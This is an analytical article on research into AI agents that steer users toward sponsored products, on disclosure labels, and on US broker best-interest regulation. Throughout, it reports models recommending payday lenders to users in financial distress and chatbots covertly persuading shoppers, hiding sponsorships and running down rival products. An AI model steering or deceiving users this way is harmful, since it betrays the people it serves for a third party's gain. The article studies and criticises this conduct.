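The payday-loan test used a system prompt that asked the model to promote two American lenders, Advance America and SpeedyCash, "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". Payday lenders make small, short-term loans at very high cost, often to people with poor credit. The user then described an emergency and asked what to do. In one version the user was a few hundred dollars short on the rent, in another they had gambled away their life savings, and in a third they couldn't afford a laptop they needed for school.

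Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the payday lenders in 0% or 1% of trials, depending on the reasoning setting. The other models tested did so at least 60% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next reached 100% with little or no reasoning. The instruction let the models decline whenever a loan wouldn't benefit the user, so it is a weak defence to say they were following instructions.

Models that behaved well with one product did not always behave well with another. When a user wanted help with a maths problem and the sponsors were study services, GPT-5.1 solved the problem and never advertised them, but it recommended payday lenders in 71% of trials. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the lenders, but it advertised the unneeded study services in 25% of its replies. A company that tested its agent only on harmless products would therefore learn little about how it handles loans.

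Maier and colleagues ran the payday test on ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They counted a promotion in 958 of 1,000 trials with the open-weight models and in all 200 with the OpenAI models.

The researchers used a keyword search that scored a reply as a promotion if it contained the name of either lender or a phrase such as "payday loan" or "title loan". This method is easy to check, but it counts "avoid payday loans if you possibly can" as a promotion. The researchers read 30 random replies and put the over-count below 2%. That sample is too small for such a precise estimate, because even if it contained no false positives, the true rate could be as high as about 10%. If one in ten of the 958 was a warning, more than 860 promotions would remain, so the overall result probably survives. But the method also counts a lender offered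 as the obvious answer the same as one listed last, after a payment plan with the landlord.

### Asking for a comparison table

In the flight test, the ten open-weight models that Maier and colleagues tested recommended the sponsor in 46.9% of trials, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten recommended the sponsor more often to richer travellers. The overall rate again depended on which model judged the replies. The same replies gave 47% under GPT-4o and 71% under the smaller GPT-4o mini.

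Mistakes in the set-up could distort the results even more. In an early version, the researchers limited the judges' answers to a length too short for some judges to reach a verdict, and the sponsored rate was 4.7%. In another, the judge had access to a model's private reasoning, which contained the word "sponsoring", and wrongly counted this as telling the traveller about the sponsorship. A regulator that set a maximum steering rate would also have to specify the judge and the procedure, because companies could otherwise pass by measuring differently.

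The researchers then added a sentence to the traveller's message asking the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models, and from 53.0% to zero for the two OpenAI models.

The paper's title credits the table, but the sentence also includes an instruction to choose on price. A different addition, a request for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and no table, cut the open-weight rate to 2.4%, so the price instruction may account for most of the reduction. That instruction is useful for flights, which differ mainly in price and time. It is less useful to a student who wants the agent to help her work out what makes a laptop acceptable.

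Instructions from the company were less effective. When Maier and colleagues added a line to the system prompt telling GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest, the rate at which it recommended the sponsored option fell from 45% to 26%. Wu and colleagues tried similar wording, and most models recommended the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still did so more than 90% of the time, even when told to consider only the customer. A company therefore can't meet a best-interest duty just by writing it into the system prompt, and would also have to check what the agent recommends.

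### Influence from outside the system prompt

Agents respond differently to sponsorship when they work for the buyer. Researchers at Columbia Business School had models shop on a web page and found that they chose a product less often when it carried a "Sponsored" badge. According to Li's *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), Wadi and Ma varied whom a shopping agent acts for in *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026). The subtitle of their paper states the result, "Role Assignment Induces Sponsorship Bias in LLM Recommenders". Together with the flight tests, these findings suggest that much of the bias comes from the job a company assigns to the model, so companies may be able to reduce it by making the agent work for the buyer.

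Sellers can also influence an agent without paying its maker. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two matched products, either headphones or coffee machines, and added a sentence such as "Only a few left in stock" to one description. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time, and took the increase as the value of the sentence. Across 113,472 trials, six of the cues won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, but their values ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the product's price. On a £500 laptop, that would be between £8 and £107. Some of this effect is not bias, because a true claim that 10,000 people bought something carries information. But an agent funded entirely by subscriptions would be exposed to the same cues.

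The order of a list can matter even more. *PriceBench* (2026) had 28 models make bookings, and five always took the first option in their most predictable setting, whatever its price or quality. A platform that controlled the order would control between 88% and 100% of those models' bookings. More capable models chose more consistently on price and quality, but presentation still affects them. Alhamoud, in *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly*, reports that influence techniques drawn from advertising research shifted product rankings in all seven models tested, including GPT-5.4.

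Li studied a subtler method, in which the agent chooses what to ask the customer. In one example, two pairs of headphones have equal battery life, but pair A sounds better and pair B is more comfortable. The buyer cares mostly about sound, somewhat about comfort and least about battery life. If the agent asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, she truthfully answers comfort, and the agent recommends pair B. On Li's invented scale, pair B is worth 0.525 to her, while pair A would have been worth 0.760.

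In the experiment, GPT-6 Sol wrote the questions, and a separate recommender saw the answers without knowing which product had a sponsor. Telling GPT-6 Sol in its prompt that the platform benefited from one product but that the model should stay helpful changed none of the 40 choices. Telling it to ask about the sponsored product's strength and not its rival's raised sponsored choices from 40% to 70%. A judge model examined 20 of those recommendations and found them all consistent with what the buyer had said.

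This is awkward for a suitability duty, which relies on information the firm collects. The firm's records could show that it asked about her needs and recommended a product that matched her answer, even though she ended up with the wrong headphones. To catch this, an auditor would have to check which questions the agent left out. The shoppers and their preferences were synthetic, so the 30-point effect shows that the method can work but not how well it would work on people.

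The experiment closest to an actual suitability test involves shares. *Sell Me This Stock* replayed 23-turn advice conversations with eight models, once using accurate market data and once using manipulated data. With the manipulated data, 65% to 99% of turns contained recommendations that didn't match the customer's stated appetite for risk. The usual quality scores barely changed, because they measure whether a share is relevant, not whether it is too risky for the customer.

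### Measuring commission in an agent

A company could test its own agent by changing only the commercial incentive and holding everything else constant. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) simulates such a test for travel agents. One model is told that the platform earns commission and writes a sales message. A second model, playing the traveller, reads either that message or a plain factual description of the same trip. A fixed formula then converts its reaction into a decision to accept or refuse.

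Over 143 paired cases, the sales message increased acceptances by 7.69 percentage points (11 extra trips) when a Qwen model played the traveller. With a Llama model the increase was 3.50 points (five trips), too few to rule out chance, but a larger run of 270 cases showed a similar, statistically significant effect.

These numbers depend heavily on Liu's choices. The cases were all close to the point where a traveller might go either way, and the formula limited the message's effect to 5% of the traveller's budget. Nobody knows whether real travellers react like the simulated ones. The paired design is still better than counting bookings, as companies normally do, because bookings can rise whether the agent found people better trips or talked them into worse ones.

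### What the tests leave open about live products

None of these experiments shows that ChatGPT, Muse or Alexa for Shopping steers its users, as View from the Wing points out. Wu and colleagues wrote the system prompts themselves, and the companies' own instructions are mostly not public. OpenAI's promise that advertising doesn't influence answers could be true despite all these results, because a model that would obey a sponsorship prompt may never receive one.

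Passing a test in which the model is told to favour a seller doesn't show that a live product is unbiased, since a company can favour a seller without telling the model. It can drop rival products from the list, put its partners first or train the model to prefer them. *CAVEAT* (2026) describes a test environment for some of these practices. Its simulated shop puts the platform's preferred products first and gives them badges, and the agent can re-sort or filter the results.

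Most of the models in the flight and payday tests are also old by now. The newest that Wu and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus, date from late 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. The replication included two open-weight Qwen models released in February and April 2026, which recommended the sponsored flight in 81% and 73% of trials. More recent evidence is mixed. Li's mild prompt, which concerned only the choice of question, had no effect on GPT-6 Sol, but this doesn't show how the model would respond to the airline prompt. Shryock's *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (November 2026) reported a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of responses choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. That is a smaller shift than the most compliant models showed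 with flights, but it came from an ad rather than an instruction to the model.

A recommendation doesn't always lead to a purchase, since a traveller who sees a $1,350 fare may look elsewhere. But chatbots do seem able to sway buyers. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that a chatbot told to promote the worse of two index funds cut correct choices from 64% to 34%.

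A company that earns money from sellers could test its own agent before each release by comparing its recommendations with and without commission, for the same customers and products, and a regulator could ask to see the results. Outside researchers can send a live agent thousands of requests, but they can't make this comparison because they can't switch off its commercial arrangements.

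## An experiment on whether shoppers notice a chatbot's steering

The flight and payday-loan tests measured what models recommended to imaginary customers. Real shoppers might ignore a sponsored suggestion or notice that the chatbot is steering them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested both possibilities on 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books.

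Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, priced at $7.40 on average, and picked one to receive afterwards. A random fifth of the books on display counted as sponsored. The researchers ran two experiments, in January and February 2026, and registered their predictions in advance.

About 400 people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The other 1,600 talked to a chatbot that showed five books at a time, one of them sponsored. The chatbot ran on one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235B or DeepSeek v3.2). Each person got one of four versions. The placement version only put the sponsored book first and kept the catalogue's descriptions. In the persuading version, the system prompt told the model to "strongly nudge" people towards sponsored books and never mention the sponsorship. The labelled version pushed just as hard,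 but participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and each sponsored book carried a "Sponsored" label. In the covert version, the prompt told the model to persuade people without arousing suspicion.

Participants then said whether they had noticed any bias, and those who said yes picked out the books they thought the system favoured. The detection score is the share of those picks that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Participants could then swap their book for $1, and they made this choice again after the researchers explained the experiment and revealed which books were sponsored.

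| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuading | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Covert | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

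### What people chose and what they noticed

Someone picking at random would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the search page had little effect on readers' choices. The placement version led to only slightly more sponsored choices than the search page, and the difference could be chance. Unlike some AI models, these readers didn't always take the first option on a list, so the order of a list may matter more when an agent does the buying than when a person picks from its suggestions.

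Telling the model to persuade raised the rate to 61.2%. The rate reached 68% with Claude Opus 4.5, which had recommended sponsored flights least often among the newer models. This may be partly because the prompt said participants had agreed to be deceived. A real shop couldn't truthfully say that, so the same model might comply less often with a company's instructions to persuade.

In the covert version, the sponsored share fell by a third but was still nearly double the share on the search page. People reported bias about as often as with the search page, allowing for chance. Openly labelled hard selling therefore persuaded more people than subtler, hidden selling. A shop that cared only about sales would lose little by obeying a labelling rule, as long as it could still write any sales instructions it liked.

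The sponsored share was 5.7 points lower with the label and warning. Salvi and colleagues report no significant reduction, but the estimate is compatible with anything from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, so a modest effect is quite possible but a large one is not. The two groups also took part in different months, which adds uncertainty to the comparison.

Only 39.9% of people in the labelled group said they had noticed bias, even though they had read a warning. This figure probably doesn't measure how many saw the label, because someone who sees an openly marked advertisement may not call it bias. In this group, 87% of the books named by people who reported bias were sponsored.

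In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 steered people towards one of two products in a hypothetical purchase, and 61% noticed, though the wording and set-up of such tests can change detection rates a great deal. About 36% of participants would have switched products if the chatbot had steered them the other way. The steering had a weaker effect on people who noticed it, but it still influenced them. Teaching shoppers to spot a sales pitch would therefore help less than one might hope.

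### How the models persuaded

Salvi and colleagues also classified the descriptions the chatbots wrote. In the persuading version, the models used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others, and tied sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often. Outright falsehoods were rare, though about 3 points more common for sponsored books.

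The models also talked down the alternatives. They added caveats or warnings to unsponsored books more often, by 55 points, and more often described them in only a flat line or two, by 42 points. These two tactics were the strongest predictors of a reader choosing a sponsored book. The evidence is only correlational, because the models chose which tactics to use in each conversation. Readers who were easier to persuade might have prompted the models to use more of these tactics.

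This is a problem for labels because a "Sponsored" tag signals that readers should be wary of the praise for one book, but a remark that a rival's plot drags appears beside a book with no tag. In the labelled version, the models used almost the same tactics as in the persuading version and occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

### How much the steered readers lost

Readers the chatbot had persuaded chose to keep their book rather than take the dollar at least as often as the others, and were about as confident that the book suited them. The differences between groups in how often readers kept their book could all be due to chance. When readers learned of the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, compared with 1.2 points in the search page group.

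Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created genuine conviction. That is reasonable, but the 5 points are a share of all participants, including those who had no book to give up. The share is larger among those who did. In the persuading version, about 152 people had kept their book, and 26 of them, or one in six, switched to cash after the explanation. With the search page, 10 of about 133 switched, or one in thirteen. Most of the people who had kept a book still wanted it after the explanation.

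Some of this tolerance probably comes from the low stakes. Nearly two thirds of all participants preferred $1 to a book they had just chosen, and in a pilot almost everyone preferred $2. People who care so little which novel they get are easy to steer and lose little by it. The researchers also drew the sponsored book at random from five that roughly matched the request, so on average it was no worse than the others.

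The dollar test can't detect every loss, though. Suppose a reader would have picked a novel worth $4 to her, and the chatbot moved her to one worth $1.50. She would keep the second novel over the dollar and still be $2.50 worse off. The researchers also didn't check whether people enjoyed the books. After collecting the data, they found that they couldn't deliver the books and paid participants the retail price instead.

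The finding on harm is hard to transfer from novels to loans and insurance, because taste can justify almost any choice of novel but not paying more to borrow the same amount. If a chatbot moved the student with the £1,400 laptop from a 24-month loan at 10% a year to one at 25%, she would pay about £208 more. She might still be content with the loan, since she would never see the cheaper one's monthly bill, so her willingness to stick with it would be poor evidence that it suited her.

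Underselling the alternatives could do particular damage in insurance. A reader steered away from a novel by a flat one-line description misses a pleasant week at most, but a customer steered away in the same way from the one policy that covers her existing illness could be without cover when she claims.

Sellers of financial products also don't pay for promotion at random. A lender that pays a high commission has to recover it, probably from the borrower. But people may take more care over a loan than over a $7 book, asking more questions and comparing offers elsewhere. Salvi and colleagues list testing only one type of product as a limitation and leave open whether the effect extends to expensive or financial purchases. The index-fund experiment, in which a chatbot persuaded people to choose the worse fund, suggests that at least some of the effect carries over to financial products.

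Low detection also matters for enforcing suitability duties, because customers usually have to complain before an ombudsman or arbitrator looks at a sale. More than three quarters of the people in the persuading version did not notice the steering, and they rated the chatbot more highly than others rated the search page.

### What earlier research on disclosure found

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, observe that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies partly or wholly on disclosure. The experimental evidence for disclosure is mixed. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people don't discount biased advice as much as they should, even when they know about the adviser's conflict. They also found that disclosure can make the advice worse. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict may feel morally entitled to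 give more biased advice, and may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect clients to apply.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) studied these two mechanisms further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Sah (2019) repeated the main study, in which advisers recommend house prices to people who know less than they do, and again found that advisers gave more biased advice when they disclosed their conflict. Disclosure had little or no effect on the people receiving the advice.

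The chatbots in the labelled version showed no sign of this reaction, as their tactics hardly changed. But the researchers kept the sales instructions fixed, whereas a company that expects shoppers to be more sceptical of labelled products can have its staff write a pushier prompt. The experiment couldn't detect exaggeration introduced by the people who write the instructions.

Disclosing a conflict of interest seems to affect professional advisers differently from research volunteers who play the role. Sah's *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* reports that disclosure typically reduces bias among working financial and medical advisers, whose professions often tell them to put clients first, but tends to increase it among volunteers where they expect advice to be self-interested. This is a point in favour of combining disclosure with a best-interest duty,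 since disclosure seems to work better on people who already accept that they owe the client something. How disclosure affects an AI company's conduct could therefore depend on whether the company sees itself as an adviser or as a shop.

Knowing about an adviser's conflict of interest doesn't always make it easier for people to say no. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found in six experiments that disclosure can lower trust in the advice while increasing the pressure to follow it, because people feel obliged to satisfy the adviser's interests. That pressure may well be weaker with software than with a human adviser in person, which would be one advantage of a shopping agent.

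### Labels in chatbots

Tang, Sun and colleagues (*GenAI Advertising*, 2024) built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers and put a small "Sponsored" link under some of them. About half of the people shown the link didn't notice it, so they couldn't use it, and only a handful of people clicked on it. Participants found answers with unlabelled advertisements more credible and helpful than answers with no advertisements, but called the practice manipulative once they knew about it. The experiment had only 179 participants across six conditions, so the comparisons of ratings are rough.

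For *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 18,000 judgments from people on where an advertisement should go in a chatbot's answer. People tended to dislike the placements that made the advertisement easiest to notice, and when it was labelled, they preferred it closer to the end. A company that designs for satisfaction would therefore put labelled advertisements later in the answer, where fewer people may read the label.

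A more informative notice can work better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. It moved views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among those who saw no notice, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a label saying the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's goal and actual instructions, including the instruction to hide that goal, and their views moved by 6.3 points.

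That halving is the best result for disclosure in this literature, and the e-book label fell well short of it. To halve the persuading version's advantage over random picking, the label would have had to cut sponsored choices by about 21 points, which is outside the range the data allow. This may be partly because people expect a shop to promote things but don't expect a chatbot to campaign. The e-book warning also told people that promotion would happen without showing them how.

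It would be hard to get a company to show such a strong notice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A card quoting an order to conceal comes close to that. A company that had to publish its instructions would surely reword them first, and could instead steer shoppers through training or its choice of products. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that people may also stop reading the card after many purchases.

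*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that notices can also change opinions of a chatbot without changing its influence. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot. Warnings about the flattery made them trust it slightly less.

### What a duty to disclose can do alone

Disclosure may change the company's behavior more than the shopper's. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that when advisers can avoid a conflict of interest, having to disclose it leads them to turn it down so that they have nothing to disclose. An AI company can avoid commissions by charging for subscriptions. If it had to state with each recommendation what it earned from the sale, earning nothing would become worth advertising. This works only if rivals and journalists draw attention to the difference, and a company that depends entirely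 on sales fees is unlikely to give them up just to improve its disclosure.

*Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) found that mandatory disclosure can make bias worse even where advisers have reputations to protect, and suggests that competition for clients may make such disclosure unnecessary. But biased advisers lose clients to competitors only if clients find out about the bias. Most of the e-book readers didn't notice the chatbot's steering, so some outside body would have to check for it.

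A disclosure rule is also worth having because a regulator can prove that a label is missing much more easily than it can prove that a recommendation was bad. But the e-book results suggest that a label would reduce steering only slightly, if at all, while the company remains free to tell its agent to persuade the shopper. A label also doesn't show whether she can afford the loan, and if the agent buys without asking her, she may not see the label until she has already paid.

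## US brokers and the move from suitability to best interest

For decades, US brokers could recommend only investments that suited the customer, even if they disclosed how they were paid. In 2019 the SEC decided that this standard was too weak and adopted Regulation Best Interest, which brokers have had to follow since 30 June 2020. The SEC wrote when it adopted the rule that disclosure alone could not satisfy it either.

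### The three tests of suitability

FINRA's older Rule 2111 now applies only where Regulation Best Interest does not, for example when a charity or a small company buys investments. The rule's three tests still matter because the newer regulation keeps them and makes them stricter.

Under the reasonable-basis test, a broker must investigate an investment well enough to understand its risks and rewards and judge whether it suits anyone at all. FINRA treats recommending a product without understanding it as a violation, even if the recommendation turns out well.

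According to FINRA's answers to common questions, a broker usually meets the customer-specific test's requirement of reasonable diligence by asking the customer about her circumstances. If she declines to answer, he can't guess, but he can still make a recommendation if he knows enough about her without the missing facts. He can generally rely on her answers unless something suggests they are wrong, or his own questions were confusing or misleading enough to make them unreliable. The exception for confusing or misleading questions is relevant to Li's experiment, in which an agent steered buyers by asking only about the sponsored product's strength. But an arbitrator might well not apply it, because each question was clear and honest on its own.

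The quantitative test covers a series of trades. FINRA sets no fixed limit but looks at measures such as the turnover rate, which is how often the broker replaces the portfolio, and the cost-equity ratio, which compares the account's costs with its value. Suppose a broker recommends 24 trades in a year to a customer with $50,000, and each costs her $150. Her account must earn 7.2% just to cover the $3,600 in costs, even if every trade looked sensible on its own. The test used to apply only when the broker controlled the customer's account, but that condition ended in 2020.

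A broker could pass all three tests with a mediocre, expensive product. The text of the rule doesn't mention cost, doesn't generally require a comparison with other products, and doesn't expressly forbid brokers to put their own interests first. Court and disciplinary decisions partly filled that last gap. In 2012 FINRA told firms that the suitability rule already barred brokers from placing their interests ahead of the customer's. Its examples included a broker who recommended one product over another because it paid a larger commission, and one who pushed his firm's new share issues to keep his job. The Consumer Federation of America later told the SEC that FINRA had enforced this principle rarely and narrowly, typically in cases about which class of mutual fund shares a broker had recommended.

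### The four obligations of Regulation Best Interest

The SEC declined to define "best interest". Instead, a broker meets the duty to put the customer first by meeting four narrower obligations.

The disclosure obligation requires a firm to tell customers in writing, before or at the time of a recommendation, about fees, conflicts of interest and any important limits on what it recommends. Under the SEC's compliance guide, firms may state fees as standard ranges, in dollars or percentages, instead of calculating a figure for each customer. A customer may therefore know roughly what the firm charges on funds but not exactly what she'll pay for the one the broker recommends.

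Most of the changes are in the care obligation. The broker must have good reason to believe that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest, must always consider cost, and should consider reasonably available alternatives that the firm offers. The suitability rule called for comparing alternatives only in certain situations, such as choosing between share classes or selling complex products.

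The SEC limited this obligation. A broker doesn't have to find the single best product, because several may serve the customer well, and doesn't have to pick the cheapest. Brokers also don't have to study everything their firm sells, which would be hard at Morgan Stanley, whose comment letter mentioned about 300 mutual funds investing in large companies alone. The SEC judges a recommendation by what the broker could reasonably have known at the time. Firms don't have to record why they made each recommendation, although the SEC suggests doing so when the choice seems unusual. An examiner may therefore find no record of which alternatives a broker considered.

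The conflict-of-interest obligation applies to the firm, not to its individual brokers. To reduce brokers' incentives, the SEC suggests that firms cap what a broker can earn across comparable funds, avoid pay scales that jump at a sales target, and check the recommendations brokers make as they near a target. Firms must abolish sales contests, quotas and bonuses tied to particular securities over a limited period. This bans a prize for selling the most of one fund in March, but still allows a bonus for total sales that month. A firm can also sell only its own products, as long as it discloses this and prevents the limited range from leading its brokers to put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's.

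The firm also bears the compliance obligation, which requires it to write and enforce policies covering the whole regulation. Under the SEC's record-keeping rules, it must keep the information it collects about a customer for at least six years after the account closes or the information changes.

A majority of the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee asked for a stricter rule that would require brokers to recommend what they reasonably believed were the best available options, and would call the duty fiduciary. The SEC adopted neither wording. It also let brokers keep charging commission, because that can be a much cheaper way to pay for advice for someone who plans to buy one fund and leave it alone. A one-off commission of 2% on a $50,000 fund costs $1,000, while an adviser who charges 1% a year costs about $10,000 over twenty years, even if the fund never grows.

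### One customer and two funds

Suppose a 45-year-old nurse has $50,000 to invest for retirement in twenty years and doesn't mind swings in share prices. Her broker offers two funds that hold the same shares in large companies, and recommends fund B. Fund A charges 0.2% a year and its manager pays the broker $500. Fund B charges 0.9% a year and its manager pays the broker $2,000. If the shares return 6% a year before charges, she ends up with about $154,000 in fund A and $135,000 in fund B.

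Recommending fund B satisfies the text of Rule 2111. The broker understands the fund, shares suit a customer who is investing for twenty years, and one purchase is not excessive trading. Under FINRA's 2012 guidance, he has still broken the rule if he chose B for the extra $1,500, but someone has to establish that motive, and he can say he preferred B's manager.

Under Regulation Best Interest, a broker's motive hardly matters. When the SEC proposed the regulation, it explained that a broker who recommends the more expensive of two identical securities breaches the care obligation, even after disclosing the conflict of interest and taking steps to manage it.

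Real funds are rarely identical, and the answer becomes less certain the more they differ. Suppose fund B also holds bonds, so it falls less in a bad year. The broker must then have good reason to believe, leaving aside his own earnings, that this feature justifies the extra cost for the nurse. The extra cost would be hard to justify for a customer who can wait twenty years, but easier for one aged 63 who needs the money soon.

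| Situation | Suitability rule | Regulation Best Interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B is identical, costs her more and pays the broker more | Allowed, unless he chose it for the commission | Not allowed, even with disclosure |
| B differs, costs her more and pays the broker more | Allowed if it suits her, unless he chose it for the commission | Allowed only if the difference justifies the cost for her |
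| B is as good for her, costs her the same and pays the broker more | Allowed if it suits her, unless he chose it for the commission | Allowed, with the conflict disclosed |
| The firm sells only B | Allowed if it suits her | Allowed if B is in her best interest and the firm discloses and manages the limit |

The last row shows the weakest point of the newer regulation. A broker has to compare only what his firm offers, so a firm that drops fund A from its range removes the comparison that would have exposed his recommendation of a worse fund. The firm can't use a narrow range to excuse a recommendation that is bad for the customer, but a fund can be acceptable for her and still be $19,000 worse than one sold by another firm.

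### What happened to annuity sales

The best evidence on whether stricter duties change what brokers sell comes from variable annuities. A variable annuity is an insurance contract that invests the buyer's savings in funds and can later pay her an income. Insurers typically pay brokers more for selling more expensive ones. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) estimated that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

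They then studied the 2016 fiduciary rule, with which the US Labor Department, which oversees workplace pensions, tried to make brokers fiduciaries when they advised on retirement savings. After the department proposed the rule, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%, and insurers began to offer relatively more low-expense products.

A comparison over time can't fully separate the rule's effect from other changes in the market. But a general slump would have reduced sales of cheap and expensive annuities alike, and sales also became more sensitive to expenses, as one would expect if brokers were paying more attention to their customers' costs. Firms seem to have changed their behaviour largely in anticipation of the rule, since its first parts didn't apply until June 2017. Some buyers who stopped getting expensive annuities may have lost a guarantee they wanted, because higher charges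 sometimes pay for one.

Courts in some states hold brokers to a fiduciary duty, and courts in others don't. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) compares annuity sales in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, where customers are much alike but the law differs. Where the duty applied, investors' risk-adjusted returns were about 0.25 percentage points a year higher. On $100,000 growing at 4%, that adds about $10,800 over twenty years.

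The same study contains the best evidence for the main objection to stricter duties, that they reduce the supply of advice. The number of affected firms was about 16% lower where the duty applied. If the firms that stay away would have served people with modest savings, the duty protects clients who still get advice but leaves some people with modest savings without it.

How worrying this is depends on why the firms stayed away. The duty may raise fixed costs, such as the salaries of compliance staff, in which case careful firms could close along with careless ones. Or it may make bad advice more expensive to give, for instance because customers can sue over it. Firms would then have a reason to improve, and those that depended on poor advice would leave. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model to tell the two explanations apart and found that both play a part. When they simulated increasingly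 strict versions of the duty, the quality of advice kept rising.

That is a good answer to the claim that a stricter duty only adds paperwork. It is less reassuring about people who lose access, because measures of advice quality leave out savers who receive no advice. A fall in the number of firms doesn't prove that many savers have lost access either, since the remaining firms can take on more customers. Countries that banned commission outright offer a harder test of the objection that stricter duties reduce access.

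A federal appeals court struck down the Labor Department's rule in March 2018, holding that the department had exceeded its powers. The department issued a new rule in 2024, but two federal judges in Texas suspended it that July, before it took effect, and the department later stopped defending it.

This left in place a 1975 definition, under which a person who advises on retirement savings is a fiduciary only if, among other conditions, he does so regularly and both sides understand that the advice will be a primary basis for the customer's decisions. A broker who makes a single recommendation, persuading a retiring worker to move her life savings out of her employer's plan, usually isn't a fiduciary under this definition, although Regulation Best Interest covers that recommendation.

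### Enforcement

The SEC brought its first case under Regulation Best Interest in June 2022, two years after firms had to start complying. It accused Western International Securities, a broker in Pasadena, California, of breaching the care obligation by selling risky bonds to retirees and other customers.

An October 2024 case against JPMorgan resembled the nurse example. Its brokers had recommended mutual funds when the firm also offered exchange-traded funds with the same portfolio at a materially lower cost. JPMorgan reported the problem itself and paid customers about $15 million, and the SEC imposed no penalty. Earlier that year the SEC settled with an arm of the pension company TIAA for about $2.2 million and with the broker First Horizon for $325,000. Amounts like these are unlikely to deter a large firm, though repaying customers at least removes the gain.

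FINRA also enforces the regulation, often against individual brokers. Its first case, in October 2022, concerned excessive trading and ended with a six-month suspension and a $5,000 fine.

Customers can't easily make up for modest official enforcement by bringing their own claims. The SEC said it did not intend the regulation to create a new right to sue, and brokers' contracts almost always send disputes to arbitration run by FINRA. Most claims settle before the arbitrators decide, and customers win damages in less than half of the cases that are decided. A settlement can be a good outcome for the customer, but it produces no reasoned decision that other firms could use to judge what the regulation allows.

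The consequences for individual brokers are also limited. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) covers the records of all US financial advisers, including brokers, from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a customer settlement or a disciplinary finding. Around half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, and 44% of these found a new one in the industry within a year. On those figures, about 72% of offenders were still advising customers a year later. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

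Those data predate Regulation Best Interest, so they describe the suitability era. They also include only misconduct that somebody noticed. A customer in a fund that grows at 5.1% rarely complains that it should have grown at 5.8%, so the records probably miss much of the harm that a best-interest duty targets.

### What carries over to shopping agents

Both sets of rules apply when a broker makes a recommendation. The SEC identifies a recommendation by looking at whether a reasonable person could take a message as a "call to action", and a message tailored to one customer is more likely to count. A shopping agent that tells a student which laptop fits her coursework and offers to buy it would easily meet that description if the product were a security.

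A broker who trades for a customer without telling her still owes the duty, because FINRA and the SEC have held that such a trade is implicitly recommended. An agent would be in a similar position if it chose and bought a laptop within a spending limit without first showing its choice to the student. If a broker has agreed to check an account every quarter and says nothing after a review, the SEC also treats that silence as advice to keep the investments. OpenAI's Dots can already watch a user's internet bill for a better deal. Under a rule modelled on the SEC's, staying silent about a cheaper contract could count as a recommendation to keep the current one.

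The duty to consider alternatives would change the answer on the £1,400 laptop. The company would need a reason, apart from its commission, to think the student was better off spending the extra £900. An agent that searches the whole web has far more options to compare than a broker does, but the SEC lets firms use a reasonable method to narrow the options and requires them to disclose and manage significant limits. Giving preference to shops that had enabled the company's own checkout, as ChatGPT once did, would be one such limit.

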